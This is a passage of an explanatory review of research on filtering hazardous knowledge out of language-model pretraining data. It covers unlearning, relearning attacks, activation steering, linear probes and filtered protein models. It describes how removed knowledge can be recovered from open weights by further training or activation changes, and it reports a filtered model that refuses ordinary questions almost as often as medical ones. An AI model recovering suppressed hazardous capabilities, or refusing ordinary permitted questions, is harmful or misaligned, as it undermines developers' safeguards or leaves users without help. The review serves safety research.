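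A relearning test also needs to distinguish what a model recovers from what the new text teaches it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a method from earlier work by Deeb and Roger. The researchers split the facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other, then train the model on one group (80% of the facts) and test it on the other. If its score on the untaught facts rises, the training text is unlikely to have supplied them. In one case, an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 28.0% to 50.5% on held-out cybersecurity questions, a strong sign that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

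A filtered model should show little or no such rise, because it has no suppressed facts to recover. If it did improve, the filter might have missed some documents, or the model might have become better at multiple-choice questions. The model might also have used a precursor, although the facts are divided to limit how much it could infer from the ones it had just learned. A cloze version of the test would help distinguish these explanations.

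### Answering from a supplied passage

The filtered models came close to the unfiltered model on the open-book test, perhaps through reading comprehension alone. But O'Brien and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge as well as the text. If Claude did so, the filtered models must have kept a good deal of general biology. The paper, however, describes the questions as trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, and if that is right, a model could answer many of them by matching words. Testing a model trained without biology on the same questions and abstracts would show which description is more accurate.

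Retained general biology would count only as the weaker kind of precursor, because someone would still have to supply the fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their models, including those with circuit breaking, withstood further training on the domain when it was combined with a supplied passage.

The closed-book half of this experiment may also help explain why the multiple-choice and cloze scores disagree. The researchers told Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest. Without the passage, the filtered models scored close to chance on these questions, even though they were multiple choice. This is some of the best evidence that shortcuts account for the filtered models' better scores on WMDP-Bio. The questions differ in other ways and may be harder, but a filtered model with useful general knowledge of the removed domain should still have done somewhat better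 than chance.

### Disturbing the activations

O'Brien and colleagues also searched for a change to a model's activations that would make it answer a small set of sample questions correctly, then applied the same change while the model answered the rest of the test. This was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it did not succeed on the cloze test.

The disturbance is the same for every question, so it can't supply hundreds of separate answers and must help the model make better use of something it already has. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is a set of general heuristics for multiple-choice questions, such as choosing long or carefully qualified answers. A small set of examples could be enough to strengthen such a heuristic.

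Alternatively, the disturbance may have given the model access to weak knowledge of the subject. If so, the right answers should generally have become more probable, and the cloze scores should have risen too. The results fit the heuristic explanation better, but they aren't conclusive. Judging by Gemma's scores, the cloze test can miss quite large differences in multiple-choice performance. A model might also know just enough to prefer one of four displayed answers, but too little to overcome differences in wording when it scores each answer alone.

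### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a filtered model more ignorant of the removed domain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on that domain with false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing text. One version was meant to look plausible to non-experts, while the other replaced the technical content with garbled school-level cell biology. They expected false beliefs to make the real knowledge harder to learn.

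The models seemed slightly slower to learn proxy knowledge in later training, at least by the multiple-choice measure. But the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology-themed text made the models more sensitive to biological terms, and so better at exploiting heuristics in the tests. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent set of false claims for the models to learn.

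A precursor could produce the same result. A filtered model has seen few documents that use the removed domain's vocabulary at length. Even a false paper shows which terms belong together and what kinds of things they refer to, and the model might then be able to apply ordinary biology it had already learned. In the reedling example, a page of wrong claims about the bird's diet and eggs could still establish that it is a small bird of the plains. A model that knew where such birds nest could then make a better guess.

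Another possible explanation is that the documents weren't entirely false. For the plausible version, the researchers told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged and alter only material at college level or above. An automatic rewrite of thousands of papers could easily have left some accurate technical statements in place too. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text can't teach correct facts "if done correctly", but that condition is hard to guarantee. Ruling this explanation out would require checking a sample of the rewritten papers for accurate facts that the test covers.

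### Test-taking skill or a precursor?

Some test-taking skills depend on knowledge of the subject, unlike always choosing the longest answer. Suppose a question asks where the reedling nests and offers a termite mound, a glacier, a coral reef and a hollow tree. A model that knows only that the reedling is a bird of the treeless plains can rule out all but the termite mound. An observer might call this elimination, a standard exam technique, but the model is also inferring the answer from related knowledge.

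Ruling out implausible answers this way should raise cloze scores at least slightly, because a model should assign a low probability to a plains bird nesting on a glacier. The filtered models' chance-level cloze scores therefore suggest that they rely more on the form of the answers than on their biological content. But WMDP-Bio's wrong answers are usually more plausible than a glacier, and differences in phrasing could easily mask small differences in plausibility.

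Reading a model's explanations can also help to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes such a check on models that had undergone unlearning. Only 40% to 47% of the multiple-choice answers they had apparently recovered looked genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Most of the apparent recovery was therefore doubtful, even though these models had once learned the material and might well have retained some of it.

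A more direct check on the disturbed *Deep Ignorance* models would be to hide the questions. If the disturbance raises the score just as much when the model is given only the four answers, it has probably made the model better at guessing. If the score rises only when the question is included, the model must be using some connection between question and answer, which would be evidence against the heuristic explanation.

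## Where could a latent precursor come from once the documents are gone?

A filtered model can pick up something useful about the removed domain in four ways. The filter may miss some documents. Harmless documents may contain stray sentences on the subject. The model may learn the component knowledge from neighbouring science. It may also infer an unstated fact from evidence scattered across many documents. Each route should leave a different trace inside the model that researchers can look for.

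### Documents the filter missed

A model learns hazardous facts directly from any document the filter missed, so it has the knowledge itself rather than a precursor. This knowledge is likely to be patchy. A probe might recover a few facts as well as it does in the unfiltered model and fail completely on closely related ones. Arbitrary details should survive about as often as facts that follow from general principles, because survival depends only on which documents the filter missed.

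The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the test documents on the removed domain, but most of those documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The 1,027 web pages in this part of the test set came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was almost certain to catch them again. O'Brien and colleagues report that it caught 98.02% of the documents without the web pages and 98.21% with them, as expected if it caught every web page. The test therefore can't show how many ordinary web pages on the subject got past the filter. A page written in lay language might not use any of the technical terms on the blocklist.

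*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes accurate labelling at scale as a critical challenge for filtering. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a low error rate made filtering much less effective, and further errors made little difference once the rate was high. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but this also makes the models worse at everything else.

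Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was roughly ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### Fragments inside harmless documents

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained a phrase or two of French. Rathi and Radford recall that people could still prompt the model to produce basic French. A document filter can't remove such phrases without also deleting the English text around them.

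Medical fragments were very common in Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, while their document classifier labelled only 18% of documents as medical. So even after document filtering, at least 59% of the original documents would remain in the corpus with some medical wording in them. Many of these will contain only a word or two, and some will be classifier mistakes, but a model trained on the filtered corpus would still see a lot of medical wording.

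Fragments show how words are used but explain little, so a model trained on them should learn vocabulary and loose associations between terms, but few detailed facts. These traces should be weaker if the developer filters individual tokens, because that removes the fragments too.

Rathi and Radford published sample answers to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid. The model trained with document filtering treated a cold as a temperature below 40°F, but listed coughing and difficulty breathing as symptoms of Covid. The model trained with medical tokens removed described both conditions as a lack of heat. One answer from each model is weak evidence, but the first looks like the output of a model that was trained on text with "Covid" near "coughing" and learned hardly anything else about Covid.

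### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

Rathi and Radford first had to decide which tokens were medical. They took a feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked 600 features that respond to medical text. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were strongly active on it. They then spread the label to adjacent tokens on which any of the features was active, so it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used that as the filter.

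They then filtered the tokens in two ways. During training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts each token. In *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model's predictions of them don't count towards the loss, so training never directly rewards it for producing them. In *token removal*, a blank marker also replaces each medical token in the input.

A model may still learn something about masked words. For example, a filter might mask everything before the comma in "The reedling nests in termite mounds, so farmers leave the old ones standing". Training then doesn't reward the model for predicting "termite mounds", but the model still reads those words, and making sense of them helps it predict that farmers leave something standing. The correction for a bad prediction passes back through the activations at the masked positions and adjusts the weights that produced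 them. The model could therefore form a useful representation of the reedling's nest site without being trained to name it. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility. Removing the tokens prevents it but leaves gaps in the text.

The relearning results are consistent with this concern. The largest model trained with masking needed only about 3 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up, compared with 13 times for token removal. The masked model may have kept representations of medical ideas, or it may have relearned faster than the token-removal model only because it had already processed the words during training.

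To measure the effect of filtering at different sizes, Rathi and Radford worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. If $C_f$ is the compute spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ is the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 20 million.

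The 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating beyond the trained models, because twenty million parameters is well below the smallest model in the series. Measuring by loss also favours token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for masking. A model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities however much it understands about medicine, so a high loss can't show that the model has no internal representation of the subject.

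The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge itself and not just the vocabulary. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. The document-filtered model did somewhat better than the token-filtered models on one of the medical exams and on a set of general medical questions, as one would expect if it had learned a little from fragments in the remaining documents.

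### Recognising medicine without knowing any

A developer who removes a hazardous subject from the training data may still want the model to refuse questions about it. A filtered model might be bad at this, since it has to recognise a subject it wasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse some medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

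The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. Only token removal had this advantage. The model with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model with document filtering generalised poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

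Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model learns to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. After token removal, medical terms are unfamiliar to the model but ordinary words aren't, so a rule such as "refuse when the words are unfamiliar" works very well. Document filtering makes this distinction less clear because medical terms still appear in the remaining documents.

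They also trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. These worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But probes trained to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered model, and also worse than on the document-filtered model. This second test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

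A filtered model may therefore recognize a domain without representing it. A researcher could find a direction that activates on every medical text and label it "medicine" even though it tracks unfamiliar words. A simple check is to show the model invented engineering jargon. If the same direction activates, it has little to do with medicine.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are a different case because O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents and let isolated terms through. If those models recognize the terms, they could have learned real but shallow associations. Whether they can distinguish subfields would be a better test of how much they learned.

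### Ingredients from the neighbouring science

Even a perfect filter leaves the neighbouring science in place. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) expresses the limits of perfect filtering in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $\mathcal{D}_H$ is the set of hazardous documents and $\Theta$ is the model's weights, complete filtering gives

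$$I(\mathcal{D}_H; \Theta) = 0$$

After filtering, nothing in the weights depends on the documents the developer removed. But the weights can still contain features, learned from safe data, that help with the hazardous task. For example, a model can infer the reedling's nest site from what it learned about related birds, even though its weights don't depend on any page about the reedling itself. The same work argues that one can't attribute the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models' slow relearning to missing information alone, because how a network organises its weights also affects how quickly it learns.

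If a precursor comes from neighbouring science, the concepts of that science should be about equally strong in both models of a matched pair. In the filtered model, a probe trained on facts about related subjects should also work on removed facts that follow from general principles, but fail on arbitrary ones, such as the name of a strain or the year of a discovery. This pattern would distinguish neighbouring science from documents the filter missed, which should preserve both kinds of fact.

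The medical models kept most of their biology and still scored near chance on medicine, but this is limited evidence that the route is weak. Rathi and Radford defined medicine broadly, so their filter also targeted human physiology, immunology, virology, neurology and medical genetics, the parts of biology most useful for working out medical answers. A filter aimed at a narrow hazardous subject would leave in place material much more closely related to that subject. Medical exams also test many arbitrary facts, such as which drug treats which condition, that nobody could derive from general biology.

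A topic filter may also miss text that improves a capability without discussing the topic. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, while they want to remove text that improves medical ability. A statistics lesson, for instance, might help a model interpret clinical trials without mentioning medicine.

### Inference across documents

A model can also learn a fact that no document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data rather than the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to experiments by Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training text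 only described this behaviour.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge by piecing together hints from different documents. In one of their five tasks, they gave a city a meaningless name and trained a model on statements of its distance from known cities. The city can be identified only by combining several distances. The model could state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without any examples in the prompt or any written reasoning. In another task, they trained models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could say whether the coin was biased.

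Later experiments suggest that this ability depends on the model. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes training models on facts about fictional chatbots and then on examples of chatbot behaviour, to test whether they could infer which chatbot produced the examples. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could do this for only some behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

The inferences may also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and concluded that the same mechanism produces both valid and false inferences. The models learn to associate a fact with an implication from very few examples, whether or not the two are actually related. A filtered model could therefore fill a gap with a convincing falsehood as easily as with the missing fact.

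If a model inferred a fact, a probe could read it from the activations, but a search of the filtered corpus would find no document that states it. The fact should appear in larger models before smaller ones, alongside false claims that the model inferred in the same way. Checking this requires the filtered corpus, which O'Brien and colleagues withheld.

These experiments also differ greatly from pretraining on filtered data. Researchers fine-tuned the models on small sets of text that all contained clues to one hidden answer. In pretraining, the clues to a removed fact might be a few sentences among hundreds of billions of tokens, with nothing to mark them as related. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

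Language models trained only on old text could be a safe way to study this question. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 and measures how surprising later events are to it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 historical events. The historical models became worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onwards.

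A model trained only on text from before a certain date has, in effect, had everything later filtered out, and nobody needs to worry about what it might reveal. But most historical events are too arbitrary to be a good test of inference. Nobody in 1913 could have worked out from reading who would win an election in 1932. Scientific results that followed from what people already knew would be a much better test, particularly if the test also included invented results that sound just as plausible.

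Modern documents can also slip into the training data of the old-text models. When the 1913 model correctly recalls a later event, its makers treat this as a sign of such leakage. That is reasonable for an election, but it could be wrong for a scientific result that the model could have worked out. A researcher would have to rule out leakage before concluding that the model inferred the result.

### Could a capable model work it out anyway?

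Sceptics of filtering argue that a sufficiently capable model could reconstruct the removed knowledge from whatever remains. People originally worked out that knowledge from general science and experiment, so in principle a model could too. It would use the same abilities that make it valuable to scientists. To prevent reconstruction entirely, a developer would have to remove much of biology and chemistry from the training data or weaken the model's general reasoning, and either would make it much less useful.

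Two experimental results support O'Brien's side of the dispute. O'Brien and colleagues reduced proxy knowledge to chance on the cloze test with little change in general ability, and Anthropic's filtered models showed no significant loss of school and college biology. On this evidence, a model can know a fair amount of the neighbouring science without reconstructing what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also see the loss of harmless text as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce, not as an unavoidable result of filtering. They call for training larger filtered models and measuring how the effect changes with size.

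Even if filtering unavoidably removes some useful science, a developer might not have to impose that loss on everyone. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable version to trusted users, perhaps by training the filtered model further on the removed text. This would limit the loss from broad filtering but would not address the possibility that the removed information could be reconstructed.

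Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from both document and token filtering increased with model size. If larger models were better at filling the gaps, one might expect filtering to become less effective as models grew, so the scaling results so far seem to be evidence against the sceptics' view.

But a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Rathi and Radford report that loss on medical text falls with compute for both kinds of model, only more slowly for the filtered ones. Write the unfiltered model's loss as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's as $bC^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives

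$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The slowdown grows with $C$ even though the filtered model keeps improving. With made-up values of 0.10 for $\alpha$ and 0.05 for $\beta$, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model's loss on medical text would still fall by about a fifth, so it would be better at medicine than before, though further behind the unfiltered model. Because safety depends on how much the model can do, a larger slowdown doesn't by itself make it safer.

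The models are also too small to settle the question. Rathi and Radford's largest has 1.8 billion parameters and the *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion. The sceptics' argument is about models that can reason through a scientific problem, and neither group had one. GPT-4o succeeded on the chatbot task and GPT-4o mini failed, which suggests that the ability to infer missing facts could appear only above a certain size. A trend measured only in small models wouldn't reveal such a change.

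Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might show "U-shaped" scaling, working better as models grow up to some size and then worse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed, or from a few that a search tool supplied. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

On present evidence, O'Brien's side is right about the models researchers have tested, but the sceptics have a good argument about models that haven't been publicly tested.

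The dispute also affects what researchers could find inside a model. If a capable model reconstructs a fact through pages of written reasoning, the fact may not be in its activations when it first reads the question. A probe applied at that point would correctly find nothing, even though the model could still reach the answer later. Rathi and Radford see this as a practical advantage, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer produces much more text for monitoring software to catch. That helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not once anyone can download the weights and run the model without a monitor.

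### Why filtering may work for facts but not for toxicity

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language than for hazardous science. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text before pretraining, then gave the models safety training. Prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes worked better on these models than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues examined filtered models from one of the groups and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour, and that a prompt containing several examples of such behaviour could still elicit it.

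The groups that trained these models suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being toxic or going along with a harmful request, which need no precise knowledge. A scientific fact is precise, and a model learns it from a few documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far.

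The routes described above help explain the difference. An insult consists of ordinary words and a hostile attitude, both of which are common in novels, news reports and arguments about sport, so removing the most toxic pages leaves both in the training data. The reedling's choice of nest site might appear in only a few dozen documents, and a filter could plausibly remove them all.

Hazardous subjects probably involve both precise facts, such as a particular measurement or the name of a strain, and general skills, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Models learn these skills from a vast range of harmless text, so a filtered model should keep most of them. Its clearest differences from an unfiltered model should be in specific facts.

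## Can probes recover the removed knowledge from a filtered model's activations?

If filtering mostly removes specific facts, a probe for those facts should succeed on the unfiltered model and fail on the filtered one. Researchers have made a similar comparison with protein models, though apparently not yet with language models. The results are easy to misread because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

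### How a linear probe works

Researchers run a model on many texts and record the activation vector $h$ for each text at a chosen layer. They then fit a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For a yes-or-no property, this is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, and the model itself stays as it was.

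An activation vector in the *Deep Ignorance* models has 4,096 numbers, so a probe on one layer has 4,097 adjustable values. When fitted to 4,097 or fewer examples, the probe can nearly always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. High accuracy on those examples is therefore not evidence that the activations contain the removed knowledge, and researchers have to test the probe on examples they held back.

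Tests of whether a probe recovers factual knowledge need to hold out whole facts, not just sentences. A probe trained on "the reedling nests in termite mounds" may get "termite mounds are where the reedling nests" right only because it has already seen the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution with pictures, keeping all the questions about one picture on the same side of the train-test split.

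Their results also show why the prompt mustn't reveal the fact being tested. They showed pictures to models that handle both images and text, and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could read almost everything about the scene from the activations, including the colours and number of background objects the questions didn't mention. Activations evidently hold detailed information about the model's input, so if a prompt contains the reedling's nest site, a successful probe shows only that the model read the prompt. To test what the model learned in training, researchers can give it claims that may be true or false and check whether the probe can tell which are true.

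Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a probe shows that information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. Availability alone still matters for a filtered model, because someone with the weights could train a probe too.

### A check with arbitrary labels

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect memorising in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs might be reading grammar from the activations, or it might just have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

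$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and memorising could account for most of its success. If it scored 55% on the control, its selectivity would be 35 points.

When the task is about facts, the control's arbitrary labels must belong to something that appears in both the training and the test claims, such as the technical terms. The control score then shows how much a probe can gain by memorising terms. If researchers instead flip a coin for each fact and hold back some of the facts for testing, no probe can predict the flips it hasn't seen, so the control score will be about 50% however much the probe memorises.

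### Why a topic probe proves little

If a probe on a filtered model distinguishes texts on the removed domain from other texts with 98% accuracy, that doesn't show that filtering failed. A text's vocabulary usually reveals its topic, so a probe can detect the topic from any activations that preserve the vocabulary. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, which is just a list of words, caught 98% of the test documents on the removed domain.

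Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input text. It gives each word its own arbitrary vector, and a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in texts on the topic. An untrained network with the same architecture is therefore a useful baseline, because anything a probe reads from it must come from the text. A simpler baseline trains the same kind of classifier directly on counts of the words in each text. If the probe on the filtered model doesn't beat both baselines, its result is no evidence that the model learned anything about the domain.

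Researchers can also write test claims so that word choice doesn't reveal which ones are true. For example, they can take true claims about two birds and swap the nest sites to make two false ones. Each word then appears equally often in true and false claims, so a classifier that only counts words should do no better than guessing.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to remove the effect of wording from the activations themselves. They take a question about a named subject, write a version without the identifying names, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

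$$\Delta v = h(\text{question}) - h(\text{anonymised question})$$

They did this for 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels, which the models had certainly read about, and 100 questions about authors invented for a benchmark. In all ten language models they tested, the differences for Harry Potter pointed in similar directions from one group of questions to the next, while those for the invented authors varied in direction.

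They describe a model trained from scratch without the concept as the ideal ground truth but consider it too expensive, so they use the invented authors instead. The differences might therefore agree even in a model that knew nothing about the Harry Potter books, because the questions about them all concern one fictional world and anonymising those questions probably removes many of the same names each time. A matched pair would rule this out, since both models would get the same questions, but it would not rule out domain recognition, which might also produce a consistent response.

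### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers write true and false claims about a removed domain and a harmless one that the filter barely touched, such as geology. They train probes on both models and test them on 400 new claims from each domain.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed domain, real task | 84% | 66% | |
| Removed domain, control task | 58% | 58% | |
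| **Removed domain, selectivity** | **26 points** | **8 points** | **18 points** |
| Harmless domain, real task | 86% | 83% | |
| Harmless domain, control task | 60% | 60% | |
| **Harmless domain, selectivity** | **26 points** | **23 points** | **3 points** |

The filtered model's selectivity is 18 points lower on the removed domain. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with the removed facts, because the filtered model read some text twice and any two training runs differ by chance. The 3-point gap on geology is a rough estimate of these general effects. Subtracting it leaves

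$$18 - 3 = 15 \text{ points}$$

as the loss specific to the removed domain. The choice of harmless domain matters here. Ordinary immunology would be a poor one for the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, because their filter discarded much of that too.

The estimated 15-point loss is also imprecise. With 400 claims, each accuracy has a typical sampling error of about 2 points. The estimate combines eight accuracies, so its typical error is about 6 points if their errors are independent, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. Testing both models on the same claims should narrow this range somewhat. Using more claims would also narrow it, but would not show how much the result varies between training runs.

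The filtered model still scores 66% on the removed domain. Suppose word counts and an untrained network both give 55%, which leaves 11 points to explain. The researchers split the claims into two halves, those that follow from general principles and those that are arbitrary. If the filtered model scores 76% on the claims that follow from general principles and 56% on the arbitrary ones, it probably has a latent precursor. If it scores 66% on both, the filter more likely missed some documents.

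The next table gives the most likely interpretation of several results, assuming that the same probes work well on the unfiltered model. If they also fail on the unfiltered model, the filtered model's scores are uninformative. For the topic probe, researchers would replace the technical terms in each text so that vocabulary alone doesn't reveal the topic.

| Topic probe on the filtered model | Facts that follow from principles | Arbitrary facts | Likeliest interpretation |
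|---|---|---|---|
| At baseline | At baseline | At baseline | No trace that these probes can find |
| Above baseline | At baseline | At baseline | Domain recognition only |
| Above baseline | Above baseline | At baseline | Latent precursor |
| Above baseline | Above baseline for some facts | Above baseline for some facts | Documents the filter missed |

A result that looks like a precursor can also come from the probe's own training. If the training claims cover other birds of the treeless plain, the probe may learn that birds of the plain nest in mounds and apply this to the reedling. Researchers can avoid teaching it this pattern by training it on true and false claims about unrelated subjects, then testing it on the removed domain. If the probe still works, the filtered model's activations must already separate true from false claims about things the model never read. The test is demanding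 because the direction that marks truth in one subject may not do so in another. Researchers would need the unfiltered model's score to tell whether that had happened.

### Probes on matched protein models

The closest thing to this experiment is the work of Maiwald and colleagues, who trained protein language models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a three-dimensional shape. An ESM-2 model learns by filling in hidden residues, much as a language model predicts words. It isn't trained on folded shapes, but it still learns something about folding, and a probe can measure how much.

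The probe predicts which pairs of residues touch in the folded protein. It reads attention weights, which are numbers showing how strongly the model draws on one position in the chain when it processes another. For residues $i$ and $j$, it estimates

$$P(\text{contact}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_0 + \sum_{l,k} \beta_{kl}\, a_{ij}^{kl}\right)}}$$

where $a_{ij}^{kl}$ is the attention between the two positions in one part of the network, head $k$ of layer $l$, and the $\beta$ values are the probe's weights. This is the same formula as for an ordinary linear probe, with attention weights in place of activations.

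Maiwald and colleagues fitted the probe on just 20 non-viral proteins, so it could not have learned anything about viral proteins from its own training. They tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral ones of similar length. They counted only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain, which are harder to predict than close neighbours. For a protein with $L$ residues, they took the probe's $L$ most confident predictions and recorded the percentage that were real contacts.

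They also tested the models in two ways that need no probe. The first was the training task, filling in hidden residues, where a higher loss means worse predictions. The second was predicting the effects of mutations. They ranked mutations by the model's probabilities and correlated the ranking with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Model size | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations | Change in precision for viral contacts |
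|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

These figures are for the filter that removes every protein classified as viral. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.173 nats means that the probability the model gives the right residue is typically about 16% lower. The changes in the mutation column are statistically significant only for the two largest models.

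Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, and the contact probe did slightly better on them after filtering, by 0.73 points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion. These proteins serve as the control, as geology did in the worked example. Subtracting their change gives a loss specific to viral proteins of about 2.4 points at 650 million parameters and 3.4 at 3 billion. Each model was trained only once, so these differences include some chance variation, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect because it grows steadily with model size on all three measures.

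As with the medical text models, the gap grows because the unfiltered models improve faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23. Training stopped after fewer than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2 models, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the loss from filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably widen the gap.

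### What the small loss on contacts suggests

The largest filtered model lost only 2.80 points on the contact probe but did much worse on mutations. With the widest filter, which also removes non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, its correlation on one set of viral mutations was 0.141, a drop of almost half from the unfiltered model's value of about 0.257. The loss on contacts would be a tenth or less of the unfiltered model's precision if that precision were at least 28%.

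The two tasks depend on different kinds of knowledge. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn a lot about contacts in viral proteins from the millions of non-viral proteins left in its training data. Whether a mutation helps or harms a virus depends more on what that virus has to do. Similarly, in the mutation results for the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of whether a protein stays stably folded. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that some kinds of prediction transfer better from non-viral to viral proteins.

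The nested filters provide better evidence for this transfer. At 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered precision on viral contacts by 1.70 points. Removing similar non-viral proteins as well more than doubled the drop, to 3.60 points. A general decline can't explain this, since precision on non-viral proteins never fell by more than 0.57 points with any filter. The model trained without viral proteins must have learned some of its ability to predict viral contacts from similar non-viral proteins, which makes this one of the clearest signs of a latent precursor in any filtered model.

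Related data seems to help only to a limited extent. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families, and the remaining families did little to compensate. The effects also varied widely by family. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss in the largest model, while the family that includes influenza showed almost no change in mutation predictions. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so performance there had more room to decline. An average over "viral proteins" therefore hides large differences between families, and an average over a removed subject in text might hide similar differences.

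### Recovering the lost performance

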